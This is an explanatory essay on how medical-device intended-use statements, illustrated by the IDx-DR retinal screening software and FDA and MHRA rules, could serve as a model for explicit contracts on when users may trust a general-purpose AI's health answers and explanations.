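# Medical intended-use statements as a model for contracts on when to trust AI outputs and explanations

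## Intended use, labeling and trust in AI

In medical-device regulation, an intended-use statement is a maker's written account, to which regulators hold it, of what a product is for, who may use it, on which patients and within what limits. In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the retina. According to the FDA record reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, health care providers may use the program to detect one disease, diabetic retinopathy beyond the mild stage, in adults with diabetes who have not already been diagnosed with retinopathy, and only with images from one model of camera. OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT takes questions about any disease from anyone. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask it about health, and since July 2026 adult users in the United States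 have been able to connect their medical records to it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health*, which first announced the health feature, said it was meant to support medical care and was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

A clinic can check whether each patient fits the IDx-DR intended-use statement. A user learns from OpenAI's disclaimer what to avoid, but nothing about which answers are likely to be right.

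### The vocabulary of device regulation

US law defines a product's "intended use" as the objective intent of the people legally responsible for its labeling, according to the rule on the *Meaning of intended uses* (2021) in the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR). Evidence of that intent includes what those people say, the product's design and the circumstances in which they distribute it. *Crafting an intended purpose* (2023), guidance from the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), defines intended use as the use that the manufacturer's labeling, instructions and promotional material describe, as an objective observer would read them. UK and EU law use the term "intended purpose", which the MHRA treats as interchangeable with "intended use".

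Indications for use are the disease or condition a device addresses and the patients the maker intends it for. The MHRA distinguishes them from the intended purpose, which it uses to mean the effect of the device. Under this distinction, detecting signs of disease in a photograph would be an intended purpose, and diabetic retinopathy would be an indication. The distinction is less clear in practice. For example, Innolitics gives much the same description of IDx-DR under both headings.

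Labeling includes the label, the instructions and any other written material that accompanies a product. It contains the indications and warnings, so it also determines what counts as off-label use, which is using an authorized product for a purpose, patient or setting that the authorized labeling doesn't cover. A physician who ran IDx-DR on a child's retinal photographs would be using it off-label.

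Clinical decision-support software gives information or recommendations to inform a decision about a patient's care. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) includes reminders, clinical guidelines, condition-specific order sets and diagnostic support in this category. Since the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, US law has excluded some of this software from device regulation. To qualify, software must not use medical images or signals, must work from medical information such as patient records and published guidelines, must make its recommendations to a health professional, and must let that professional independently review the basis for them. IDx-DR does not qualify because it analyzes images. A program that advises patients directly does not qualify either, though under other policies the FDA chooses not to enforce device requirements for some decision-support functions.

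The manufacturer writes the intended-use statement and decides how detailed to make it. Being vague helps the manufacturer little, because the MHRA reads each element of the statement as broadly as possible and a broad claim needs broad evidence, according to developer guidance from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Who reviews the statement depends on the device's risk. The FDA reviewed IDx-DR's before the product went on sale. In Britain, the reviewer is often an Approved Body, an organization that the government designates to assess devices. Low-risk devices may get no outside review before launch. For example, the maker of TORTUS, a program that uses a large language model to turn consultations into clinical notes, itself declared the product a Class I device, the lowest-risk class, according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*, an account of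 a February 2026 meeting. Clinicians, hospitals and patients then rely on the statement, though most patients will never read it.

Device law applies only to products with a medical purpose. For those products, the stated intended use determines the risk class (I, IIa, IIb or III in Britain), and the class determines the evidence the maker must produce. The British digital health provider Numan currently positions its AI health coach, Nu, as a wellness tool, outside device law. Numan plans to have Nu explain customers' own blood-test results, and participants in the MHRA workshop thought the coach would approach the boundary of device law once it began to interpret such data in order to manage, diagnose or treat a condition. Even if the underlying language model did not change, a new medical purpose would be enough to require a risk class, an evidence file and monitoring after sale.

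### General-purpose models and the people around them

All of this assumes that somebody can say what the product is for. That is hard for general-purpose models, and Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, trace the difficulty to how developers train them. The developer of a task-specific system starts with the task, collects inputs paired with correct answers (such as retinal photographs with expert graders' verdicts) and trains the system to reproduce those answers. Developers train general-purpose models by self-supervision, in which the correct answers come from the training data themselves. For a language model, they hide words in a large body of text and train the model to fill the gaps. The model forms an internal representation of language, which other people can then use for tasks nobody trained it to do. The EU's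 AI Act, which Wang and colleagues quote, defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality, performs many distinct tasks competently and can go into a variety of downstream products.

Wang and colleagues think a model stays in this category even after further training on medical material. A company can fine-tune a model (adjust it with additional data) without knowing how the developer built it, and without the developer knowing what the company plans to use it for.

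Knowledge that the maker of an older device held itself is now split between separate firms. IDx built the retinal software, chose its use and sought the FDA's authorization. When a product is built on another firm's model, the developer trains and supplies the model, while the device maker builds the medical product, decides what it is for and markets it. The US rule already covers a similar split for ordinary goods, requiring a distributor or seller who intends a different use from the supplier's to provide labeling for that use. By that logic, a device maker could not avoid this duty by pointing to the developer's general description of the model. The clinician uses the finished product and decides on care. The patient is affected by the result, usually without having seen the labeling or chosen the software.

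OpenAI develops ChatGPT and offers it directly to the person with the symptom, with no separate device maker and often no clinician in between. A Florida man sued the company in July 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had given him dangerous medical recommendations that delayed his care for a pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health* reports that an OpenAI executive called it an oversimplification to treat chatbots as the whole story behind people's medical decisions, and repeated that the company does not intend ChatGPT for diagnosis or treatment. The allegation is unproven, but it concerns reliance on the sort of answer that the disclaimer was supposed to cover.

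### Trust as belief in a contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi et al., 2021) begins with trust between people, where one person trusts another if she believes that the other will act in her interest and accepts being vulnerable to the other's actions. Trust therefore requires risk, so trust is not involved when nothing can go wrong or when the user already knows the answer. A loan officer, for example, can trust an AI credit score only if a default would do harm and the officer understands that the score could be wrong.

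Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model's correctness means knowing the patterns that separate its right answers from its wrong ones, rather than simply believing that the model is correct, as is usually assumed. They give the example of a credit-scoring model that sorts applicants into two classes and is right half the time, no better than chance. If its errors follow a pattern, an explanation of its behavior can reveal that it is more often right about some kinds of applicant than others. With invented numbers, it might be right about 80% of salaried applicants and 20% of self-employed ones, with equal numbers of each. Overall accuracy is still 50%, but a loan officer who has seen the explanation can use the scores for salaried applicants and disregard the rest. The explanation doesn't improve the model, but it lets the officer anticipate when the model will be right, provided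 that the explanation is accurate and next year's applicants resemble this year's.

Jacovi and colleagues, drawing on the philosophy of trust, use the term "contract" for a specified behavior that the user expects the system to maintain, such as being correct on certain cases. By their definition, a person trusts a model to maintain a contract when the person believes it can do so and accepts vulnerability to the model's actions. Other contracts might concern privacy or equal treatment of racial groups. A model can maintain one contract and break another, so the question of whether someone trusts "the AI" is unclear until the contract is specified.

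A contract should also specify the context in which it applies. A model that classifies medical samples may do well on samples like those in its training data and badly on samples with rarer features, even though the contract appears to be the same in both cases. Intended-use statements already specify context. The statement for IDx-DR describes a behavior (detecting a disease at a certain stage) and the patients and camera for which a clinic may expect it.

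Jacovi and colleagues call a model trustworthy to a contract if it is capable of maintaining the contract, and they call a person's trust warranted only if that capability causes it. If a user trusts a model because of its polished interface, the trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent. Making the model's predictions worse would not reduce that trust, but it would reduce trust based on the model's performance. Researchers could test for this difference in a laboratory by measuring users' trust, secretly degrading or improving the model, and measuring again, though doing this with a device in clinical use would be irresponsible. There is some evidence that interfaces can produce unwarranted confidence. Jacovi and colleagues cite a case in which one raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. A related concept in device regulation is automation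 bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA presentation by Faruq and Deoras (2026), lists both following bad advice and failing to act because no prompt appeared under automation bias.

On this account, warranted trust can arise in two ways. A user gains intrinsic trust by understanding how the model reasons and finding that this matches good reasoning on the task. This requires a faithful explanation, one that describes what determined the output, and a user who already has some idea of good reasoning on the task. A layperson without that idea gains no intrinsic trust from even a clear explanation. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's record, as shown by tests, data from real use or an expert's opinion. This trust is only as good as the match between the tested cases and the cases the user will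 meet.

Medical regulation draws on both extrinsic and intrinsic trust. A family doctor who uses IDx-DR relies on a clinical trial and the FDA's assessment of it, which is extrinsic trust. The US exclusion for decision-support software depends on a professional's ability to review the basis of a recommendation, which is closer to intrinsic trust. Patients who ask a chatbot about their symptoms have little basis for either, because they can seldom judge the medical reasoning, and a good average benchmark score may be weak evidence that the chatbot will answer their own question well.

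### Three things called a contract

Jacovi and colleagues favor the word "contract" partly because it implies that the developer has an obligation, even where the agreement is only a social one. But their definitions don't include a party who could enforce that obligation, and people use "contract" for at least three arrangements that differ in who, if anyone, can enforce them.

A company can publish a promise about how its product behaves, and users may come to depend on it even though no regulator checks the promise or approves changes to it. Participants in the MHRA's workshop suggested a similar approach for health products that are not medical devices. Makers could publish an intended-purpose statement as good practice, or a "disqualification statement" explaining why the product is not a device and what guardrails keep it from becoming one. The MHRA would not enforce either statement.

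A regulatory commitment is a duty that a maker owes to a public authority as a condition of selling a product. The FDA's authorization of IDx-DR required warnings and performance data in the labeling. It also came with a protocol that specifies how large a software change must be before the company has to file a new submission to sell the altered version. The authority enforces these duties, and patients benefit even if they have never heard of them.

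A legally enforceable agreement binds the parties who made it, and either can sue the other for breach. A developer's agreement to license its model to a device maker is one example, and a hospital's purchase contract is another. The patient is normally not a party to either. The same sentence can be both a regulatory statement and a contract term, as when a hospital copies a device's authorized indications into its purchase contract.

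A "trust contract" is an explicit statement of the behavior a user may rely on and the conditions under which it holds, whether or not anyone can enforce it. A developer contract is a trust contract that the model developer issues and that is enforceable against the developer through law, regulation or an agreement. Medical device makers have worked under something like this for decades, but they choose the device's task before they write the statement. Customers of a general-purpose model keep finding new tasks for it after the sale. The question is whether anyone could hold the developer of such a model to a comparable statement about its outputs and explanations, and what the developer could truthfully promise in it.

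## What an intended-use statement contains and how it is tested

A medical device maker can claim only what it can support with evidence. According to the MHRA's *Crafting an intended purpose in the context of software* (2023), a stated purpose is probably unsuitable if the maker can't gather clinical evidence or run a trial to show that the device performs well enough to fulfil it. The NHS's *Writing the intended purpose statement for software medical devices* gives developers the same advice. Each clause of a statement therefore requires evidence, and a maker without it has to change the clause or run another study.

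### The elements of a statement

The MHRA's template has four elements: the device's function, population, users and environment. For function, the broadest element, the maker describes the software's inputs and outputs, the medical condition it concerns, where it fits in the patient's care and what the user should do with the result. The same output can need different evidence depending on how the user acts on it. A retinal result that prompts a community optometrist to refer a patient needs different evidence from one that a hospital consultant uses to choose a treatment, and the MHRA won't assume that evidence for one use applies to the other.

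The population element covers the patients the product is for and those it should not be used on (the contraindications). The MHRA reads gaps in a statement broadly, so a maker that gives no age range needs evidence for patients of every age. The user element covers qualifications, experience and training. The environment element covers the place of use and the hardware, operating systems and other software the product depends on. The maker also has to record foreseeable misuse, which informs the design and the risk assessment.

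The MHRA uses an invented retinopathy product to show how to draft an intended-use statement. The maker's first draft promises "monitoring disease progression in patients with diabetes" and alerts about when to refer them. But the maker trained the software only on people aged 40 to 70 with type 2 diabetes, and hasn't shown that it works for anyone else. The revised statement drops the monitoring claim and limits the software to helping trained optometrists identify stage 1 retinopathy in adults of those ages with confirmed type 2 diabetes, using one make of scanner running either of two versions of its operating system. It also commits the maker to a sensitivity of at least 97% (the share of people with the disease whom the test flags) and a specificity of at least 88% (the share of people without the disease who test negative).

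A well-drafted statement can still fail if the evidence doesn't match it. In another of the MHRA's examples, a maker writes a suitable statement for software that helps general practitioners (GPs) look for gall bladder cancer in ultrasound images of adults aged 18 to 70. The reviewers find that specialist radiographers at a single UK center collected all the data on one type of ultrasound system. More than 80% of the patients were women, and their ages ranged from 43 to 79. Nobody had checked whether GPs could operate the software, or whether it worked with the scanners common in community clinics. The maker has to run a study with GPs and restrict the product to patients aged 45 to 75. Authorization comes two years late, and the maker then plans another study to add younger adults.

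Products that do several unrelated things are harder to test. The MHRA describes software that reads electronic health records and makes separate predictions, such as the risk of sepsis and the risk of cardiac arrest, which the maker sells as one triage product. No single trial could test the combined purpose, so the maker needs evidence for every module, and good results for some of them don't cover the rest. (A general-purpose model doesn't even come with a list of modules.)

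### IDx-DR, clause by clause

The US authorization for IDx-DR, FDA file DEN180001, contains all of these elements. Digital Diagnostics' *Indications for Use* now calls the device LumineticsCore. The table lists the limits in the FDA record, as reproduced by Innolitics, and the evidence each one required. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes the single trial that produced most of that evidence.

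| Part of the statement | Limit for IDx-DR | Evidence it called for |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Detects disease automatically, with no clinician reading the images | Accuracy of the software's own result, compared with expert grading |
| Condition | Diabetic retinopathy beyond the mild stage | A fixed definition of the disease on a standard severity scale |
| Patients | Adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy | A trial in patients of that description |
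| User | Health care providers, after training | A trial with operators who had never photographed an eye |
| Setting | Primary care clinics | A trial at primary care sites |
| Inputs | Two good-quality color photographs of each eye from a Topcon NW400 camera | Repeat tests with different operators and cameras of that model |
| Role of the output | Decides whether the patient needs an eye examination | Accuracy for that yes-or-no decision |
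| Exclusions and warnings | Not for glaucoma, other eye diseases or diagnosing diabetes | None, because the maker claims nothing about them |

According to the American Academy of Ophthalmology (2018), the software either reports disease and advises referral to an eye care professional, or reports a negative result and advises another test in 12 months. A negative result doesn't mean the patient's eyes are healthy. In the trial, 11 patients had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, and the software flagged only five of them. IDx hadn't designed the software to find glaucoma, and the labeling includes a warning that it doesn't screen for it.

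Digital Diagnostics also lists contraindications. Clinics shouldn't use the product on patients who are pregnant, who report blurred vision, floaters or vision loss that glasses can't correct, or who have been diagnosed with macular edema (swelling at the center of the retina) or certain severe forms of retinopathy. Apart from pregnant patients, these groups match the trial's published exclusion criteria, so the trial provides no accuracy figures for them.

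The software enforces part of the input clause. Before it looks for disease, it checks whether the photographs show the right area of the retina and are sharp and well exposed, and it alerts the operator within seconds if they aren't. In the trial, an operator could try three times, then widen the patient's pupils with eye drops and try three more. If the images were still too poor, the software gave no result for disease. This is a scope check, a technical control that detects a request or input outside the stated use and refuses it, flags it or passes it to a person.

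When the software gives no result, the labeling calls for an immediate retest or a referral. It also warns that a failure to get a result after eye drops may mean cataract or sight-threatening retinopathy. The trial data support this caution. Of the 33 patients whose images the software rejected, 10 (30%) had the disease, compared with 24% of the patients who received a result. The group is small, but a clinic that treated "no result" as "no disease" would have missed those ten cases.

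### The trial and its thresholds

Abràmoff and colleagues enrolled 900 adults with diabetes at ten US primary care sites between January and July 2017. Clinic staff operated the software after a single four-hour course. A certified ophthalmic photographer later took wider, stereoscopic photographs of the same patients' eyes and a scan of the center of the retina. Three experts at a reading center in Wisconsin graded the photographs by majority vote without seeing the software's results. IDx paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software before the trial began and kept the company away from the software and the results until the data were final.

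The reading center and the software both produced results for 819 patients. The software flagged 173 of the 198 who had the disease, an observed sensitivity of 87.4%, and gave a negative result to 556 of the 621 who didn't, an observed specificity of 89.5%. Partway through the study, the researchers began recruiting patients with high blood sugar to find enough cases. They used a statistical model to correct the specificity for this change, and the main results were 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity. The software gave a usable result for 96.1% of the patients whom the reading center could grade.

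After discussions with the FDA, the researchers set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity, and the software exceeded both. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below 85%, and a clinic should treat the measured 87% as an estimate rather than a guaranteed minimum. The formal statistical test used lower thresholds, 75% for sensitivity and 77.5% for specificity, and the software passed both comfortably. It would have passed even if it had been wrong about all 40 patients whom the reading center couldn't grade, although sensitivity would then have fallen to 80.7%.

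An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset. Abràmoff and colleagues think sensitivity was lower in the trial partly because the reading center worked from wider and better images than clinic staff could supply, and partly because the trial enrolled patients less selectively. A statement that quoted the laboratory figure would have overstated sensitivity in primary care clinics by about ten percentage points. This is the practical reason for testing a device with the users, patients and equipment its statement names.

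IDx tested consistency separately. Three operators photographed 24 patients ten times each, using two NW400 cameras, and the software gave the same result every time for 23 of the patients. This is good evidence about the NW400 but provides none about other models. EyeArt, a rival retinopathy program, is also limited to specific cameras, and its FDA *Indications for Use* form lists two Canon models as well as the NW400.

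### Why the patient group is part of the claim

Sensitivity and specificity start from patients whose true condition is known. A clinician starts from the result and wants to know whether a patient whom the software has flagged really has the disease. The measure for this is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive results that are correct. It depends on the prevalence, which is the share of tested patients who have the disease:

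PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

In the trial, 198 of 819 patients had the disease, a prevalence of 24.2% (the paper reports 23.8%). The table below applies the trial's observed accuracy to a clinic where 10% of patients have the disease.

| | Trial: 819 patients, 24.2% with the disease | Clinic: 1,000 patients, 10% with the disease |
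|---|---|---|
| Correct positive results | 173 | 87 |
| False positive results | 65 | 94 |
| Missed cases | 25 | 13 |
| Correct negative results | 556 | 806 |
| Positive predictive value | 73% | 48% |
| Negative results that are correct | 96% | 98% |

At the clinic, the same software with the same accuracy would be wrong slightly more often than right when it gave a positive result, because there are more healthy people to flag by mistake. (With the adjusted specificity of 90.7%, the PPV would be 51%.) If a maker quoted the 73% without describing the trial's patients, many clinics couldn't reproduce it.

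The prevalence in the trial is partly a result of its design. The researchers recruited some patients because they had high blood sugar, and these patients accounted for 101 of the 198 cases. Of the 500 patients they enrolled without this criterion, 97 (19.4%) had the disease, and at that prevalence the PPV would be about 67%. Patients at an ordinary primary care clinic probably resemble those 500 more than they resemble the whole trial group.

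Whether 48% is acceptable depends on what happens after a positive result. With IDx-DR, the patient is referred to an eye care professional. The FDA judged that false positives posed no significant risk, since people with diabetes should have a yearly eye examination anyway. If a positive result led straight to laser treatment, the same figure would be alarming. So a reviewer needs the clause on the output's role to assess the patient clause.

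The calculation also assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same when the patients change, and they may not. In the trial, the software caught every patient above a certain level of severity and missed only milder cases, so sensitivity could be lower at a clinic with mostly mild cases. Specificity was higher in patients over 65. *Real-world performance of the AI diagnostic system IDx-DR* describes the product's use on inpatients at a specialist diabetes center in Germany, where it sorted them into four grades of disease. The US trial can't show how well the product does that, because the patients and the output are different.

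### When a general claim covers a specific one

A maker may have permission to sell a device for a general use and then want to advertise it for something more specific. In the United States, the answer often determines how much evidence the maker must produce. Many devices reach the market through a 510(k), a submission showing that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale. A device with a new intended use may instead need premarket approval, for which the maker has to establish safety and effectiveness directly. (IDx-DR used a third route, called De Novo, for novel devices of low or moderate risk that have no equivalent on the market.)

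The FDA's *General/Specific Intended Use* (1998) explains how the agency decides whether a specific use falls within a device's general use, though it offers no firm rule. Reviewers consider whether the specific use brings new risks, how much it would affect public health, and whether doctors already regard it as part of the general use. They also consider whether the general use's measures of success still apply, whether the device is a tool in the physician's hands or the treatment itself, and whether the specific use requires another product. Finally, they consider whether the maker has made the device less suitable for its general use by changing its design.

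A general claim for a medical device can cover one specific use but not another. An ultrasound maker with clearance for evaluating soft tissue could add a claim about distinguishing small structures such as tendons and nerves, because this only described finer detail in the same images. But the FDA did not accept that the general claim also covered telling malignant breast lesions from benign ones. A false negative there could lead a doctor to postpone a biopsy, a much greater risk than in general ultrasound work. Similarly, a claim for cutting soft tissue with a laser didn't cover reshaping the eye to correct nearsightedness, because that use could damage vision and its success depends on how well the patient sees afterwards.

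The FDA accepted a narrower patient group for a blood test that identifies *H. pylori*, a bacterium linked to ulcers. The maker had a general claim for ulcer patients and wanted to name children specifically, and much was already known about the test at different ages. But the agency rejected a request to use a test for a rare clotting-factor deficiency to predict strokes in adults without symptoms. The laboratory measurement was the same as in the original use, but a positive result could now send large numbers of apparently healthy people for invasive tests. The FDA says most requests to add a specific use succeed.

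These decisions seem to conflict with the MHRA's advice that greater specificity is usually simpler and safer, but the effect depends on what the maker is specific about. Restricting IDx-DR to adults reduces the number of people for whom IDx needs evidence. Changing "evaluates soft tissue" to "separates malignant from benign lesions" adds a conclusion that a doctor may act on, and nobody tested that conclusion for the general clearance. Makers have often misjudged this. In *Promoting Devices for Specific Indications Based Upon a General Clearance*, Shapiro (2003) wrote that many were surprised when the FDA told them that their promotion went beyond their clearance, which depends on how the law treats promotional claims.

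### When the product or its use changes

A change to the product or its use can require a new review, because the evidence applies only to a particular product and use. In Britain, a maker that changes its statement must update the evidence and submit the change to the Approved Body, if one is involved, according to the NHS's *Writing an intended purpose statement for software medical devices*. *Artificial Intelligence*, a textbook chapter from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, gives an example under EU law. If software for detecting one form of dementia learns in use to detect two others, it has a new intended purpose and needs a new assessment, even though nobody planned the change. Someone other than the maker who gives a device a new purpose and puts it on the EU market generally takes on the maker's legal duties.

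How much new evidence a maker needs depends on what has changed. After the maker of IDx-DR revised the on-screen steps for operators, it ran a new usability study with untrained operators and relied on the original trial for accuracy, according to the 2021 clearance that Innolitics reproduces. A 2022 clearance covered a new version of the software. In the maker's comparison, 95.2% of patients got a usable result with the new version, down from 96.4% with the original, which was close enough for the FDA to find the two versions equivalent, as Innolitics records. The MHRA also warns of "function creep", in which a maker keeps adding features until the original statement no longer describes the product and the evidence no longer supports it.

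Makers of AI products often want to retrain them on new data, and filing a submission for every significant change would slow them down. A predetermined change control plan lets the FDA authorize such changes in advance. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), the maker describes each planned change, explains how it will develop and test the change and what result counts as a pass, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA authorizes the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. The 2018 protocol for IDx-DR, by contrast, only identified which changes needed a new submission. The FDA kept these three parts of the plan when it reissued the guidance in August 2025.

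In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, a program helps primary care providers assess photographs of skin lesions. The maker validated it with one camera, and its plan allows for phones and tablets that meet a minimum camera specification. Once tests show that the program works equally well on two new smartphones, the maker can add them and update the labeling. It can't add a thermal camera, because the plan doesn't cover that technology. It would also need a new submission to release a version for patients to use themselves, even if the analysis is the same, because the new users bring risks the plan didn't address.

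A model can also improve in ways the plan doesn't cover. In another example, a maker retrains hospital software that detects when a patient's condition becomes unstable, and notices that it can now predict instability before it starts. This capability may be real and useful, but the maker can't add it to the indications without a new submission, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions.

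By law, changes under a plan must stay within the device's intended use. The FDA generally expects them to stay within the indications too, though it may allow an exception such as adding a compatible device. The maker must also follow its own test protocol. In a third example, a maker retrains ventilator software as planned but needs a new submission because it judges the results against a different reference standard than its protocol specifies. Departing from a plan generally puts the device in violation of federal law, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

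Users need to know about the plan because the product they bought may change. The FDA recommends that the maker disclose the plan in the labeling, update the performance figures, and explain how it tested each change. The agency's public database has a field for these plans, which is marked "No" for the Topcon NW400, a device the agency cleared in 2014.

The use of predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) is spreading beyond the United States. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalized a document on how national agencies can adopt them. The FDA's version works best for changes that a maker can list in advance, and the agency recommends that each plan include only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The FDA is still working out its approach to devices built on generative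 AI, and in August 2026 it asked for public comment on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

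## How the law decides what a product is intended for

US law judges a product's intended use by objective intent, which prevents a maker from avoiding trials and reviews by leaving the medical purpose out of its written statement. In one criminal case, a federal judge told the jury that a product's intended use is what a reasonable person would conclude the seller meant it for, given all the relevant information. The FDA cites that instruction in the Federal Register (2021), where it explains its current rule and answers critics who wanted a narrower one.

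### Claims, design and circumstances

Some of those critics wanted the FDA to consider only promotional claims. The agency refused, arguing that Congress wrote "intended" in the statute, not "claimed". It took this argument from four dissenting Supreme Court justices in a 2000 tobacco case. The majority left the question open, but lower courts have repeatedly considered other evidence.

The agency also had a practical reason. In one case a man imported the active ingredient of a cough suppressant and sold it for recreational use, and five customers died in the four months his company operated. The ingredient wasn't a controlled substance, so prosecutors relied on the FDA's statute instead. (Many of the leading cases concern drugs, for which the FDA has an almost identical rule.)

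Claims can be express or implied. The FDA gives "CardioCalm" as an example of a device name that implies an effect on the heart. Claims don't have to be public. A Texas court called it absurd to count only statements that a company had published to the market, and the government has also used training sessions, internal memoranda and instructions to sales staff as evidence. An AI company's internal messages about who will use a product and for what could count too.

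If a product's design suits a use that the maker doesn't mention, the design is evidence that the maker intends that use. If a company sells a stent for one purpose but sizes it for another, the size suggests that the company intends the second purpose. The FDA doesn't always review a software function that the maker has built in but locked, but the maker must get any authorization it needs before unlocking it.

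The circumstances of a sale can be evidence of intended use even when the seller says nothing. In a 2001 case over the sale of laughing gas balloons outside a rock concert, the court thought the lack of any label might strengthen the government's case, because buyers and sellers already understood what the gas was for. But the FDA doesn't treat a company's safety warnings to doctors about an unapproved use as evidence of intent. Otherwise companies would have a reason to keep quiet about dangers they knew of.

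Companies have objected that the First Amendment protects truthful statements about their products. The FDA answers that it uses speech to show what a product is for, much as a prosecutor uses a defendant's words to show motive. In 2012 a federal appeals court held that the government couldn't prosecute a drug company's representatives merely for truthfully promoting a lawful off-label use of an approved drug. The same court later explained that promotional speech could still serve as evidence of an unapproved intended use. The court limited the 2012 ruling to approved drugs, so it gives little help to a company whose product has no authorization.

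### Adulteration and misbranding

A device sold for an unauthorized use may be "adulterated", "misbranded" or both, and neither word has its everyday meaning. Even a device in perfect condition is adulterated if it needs premarket approval that its maker doesn't have. A device is misbranded if its maker didn't send the FDA a required 510(k) notification before marketing it.

A device can also be misbranded because its labeling lacks adequate directions. eCFR's *Medical devices; adequate directions for use* defines these as directions that let a layperson use the device safely and for its intended purposes. Directions may be inadequate if they leave out one of those purposes. A maker that disclaims a use will probably have written no directions for it, so if the FDA finds that the use was intended, the missing directions are a violation too.

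The FDA usually starts with a warning letter and can then seek a seizure, an injunction or civil penalties. Criminal cases are also possible. In 2008 a federal appeals court upheld a misbranding conviction over a sterilizer, partly on evidence that a larger version differed enough in chamber size, chemistry and operation to need its own FDA review.

### Off-label use and the 2021 rule

An intended-use statement binds the maker much more than the clinician. A health professional can generally use a legally marketed device for a purpose outside its labeling if they think it would help a particular patient, and Congress wrote this freedom into the device statute. The FDA reviews evidence about groups of patients, while the professional weighs the likely benefits and risks for one patient. The maker can ship a device without asking how a doctor plans to use it.

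Off-label use can be lawful without being well supported by evidence. In its 2020 proposal for the rule, the FDA cites a study of 46,000 patients that linked unapproved uses of prescription drugs to adverse events, especially where strong evidence for the use was lacking. The study covered drugs rather than devices. It found an association, so it can't establish how many of those events off-label prescribing caused.

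Until 2021, the FDA's rule included a sentence requiring a manufacturer to provide labeling for an unapproved use if it knew, or had notice, that its product was being used that way. Read literally, that sentence gave a company new legal duties whenever it learned that doctors were using its product off-label, even though doctors were free to do this. Reed Smith's *FDA clarifies evidence and knowledge requirements in intended use final rule* treats the removal of the sentence as one of the main changes.

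The FDA proposed dropping the sentence in 2015. Its 2017 version instead referred to "the totality of the evidence", and industry groups petitioned against it as a new and unsupported standard. That version never took effect. The 2021 rule removed the old sentence and added that the FDA will not regard a firm as intending an unapproved new use of an authorized device "based solely on that firm's knowledge" that health care providers are using it that way.

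The word "solely" limits the protection. One commenter asked the FDA to delete it because it implies that knowledge can still count alongside other evidence. The FDA kept it for that reason. If a company knows surgeons are using its device off-label and has changed the design to suit them, both facts could be used against it. But knowledge combined with a communication that the FDA's guidance allows, such as sharing scientific articles in some cases, isn't enough by itself.

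### Would the proviso protect a chatbot?

The proviso does not apply to a chatbot that the FDA has never authorized and that the public uses to ask about symptoms, for two reasons. First, it covers only devices that the FDA has approved, cleared, otherwise authorized or exempted from premarket notification. Second, it covers only knowledge of use by health care providers, not by patients at home. The Federal Register defines these providers as people licensed or otherwise authorized by a state to prescribe, order, administer or use medical products professionally.

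The FDA confirmed the first point in a footnote, which states that its position on knowledge does not apply to products "not already legally marketed as medical products for at least one use." A developer therefore couldn't rely on the proviso even if every user of the unauthorized chatbot were a doctor. Getting one narrow medical function authorized would protect the developer for what it knew about professionals' off-label use of that device, but not for what it knew about patients' use.

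The concept of off-label use doesn't fit this situation well. Off-label use means departing from an authorized label, usually with a professional taking responsibility for the departure. A chatbot that was never authorized has no such label, and a person asking it about chest pain at night has no professional involved.

Failing to qualify for the proviso doesn't make the chatbot a medical device, because the general rule then applies, under which a company's knowledge of how people use a product "may" show its intent. How much that knowledge proves would depend on the other evidence. In a 1992 case, a maker of surgeons' gloves argued that it hadn't intended them for medical procedures. The court disagreed, partly because the maker's only customer, the US government, bought the gloves only for medical use. A chatbot developer could argue that its customers also write code, plan holidays and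 draft letters, so medical use is much weaker evidence of intent than it was in the glove case.

That reply is reasonable for a general chatbot but weaker for a health feature. When a company invites users to connect their medical records, as OpenAI does, the FDA can point to the company's own design and marketing instead of relying on what users do. The agency would still have to show that the intended use was medical under the statute, such as diagnosing or treating disease. Telling a user which disease probably caused a laboratory result fits that definition much more clearly than explaining a word in the report, which is a doubtful case.

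### Intended purpose in Europe

The EU's Medical Device Regulation ties intended purpose more closely than US law does to what the manufacturer writes. It defines the term as the use for which a device is intended according to the manufacturer's label, instructions, promotional or sales material and clinical evaluation. It has no equivalent of the open-ended US reference to the circumstances of distribution. It is therefore less clear how much evidence of customers' medical use matters, though the manufacturer's advertising counts along with its instructions.

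Article 7 of the regulation also bans misleading claims about a device. A manufacturer may not claim functions the device lacks, create a false impression about diagnosis or treatment, or fail to tell users about a likely risk of using the device as intended. It also may not suggest uses outside the purpose for which the device went through its conformity assessment. This last ban resembles the US treatment of off-label promotion, but Article 7 applies to devices, so a regulator must first decide whether the product is one.

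BioSemi sold a system for recording electrical activity in the human brain and said that it wasn't for medical use. Brain Products, a competitor, argued that the system was a medical device because it investigated a physiological process, and that BioSemi couldn't sell it without certification. In *Brain Products* (2012), the Court of Justice of the EU held that a product for investigating a physiological process is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose. The court noted that many sports products measure how organs work without any medical use, and saw no justification for certifying all of them.

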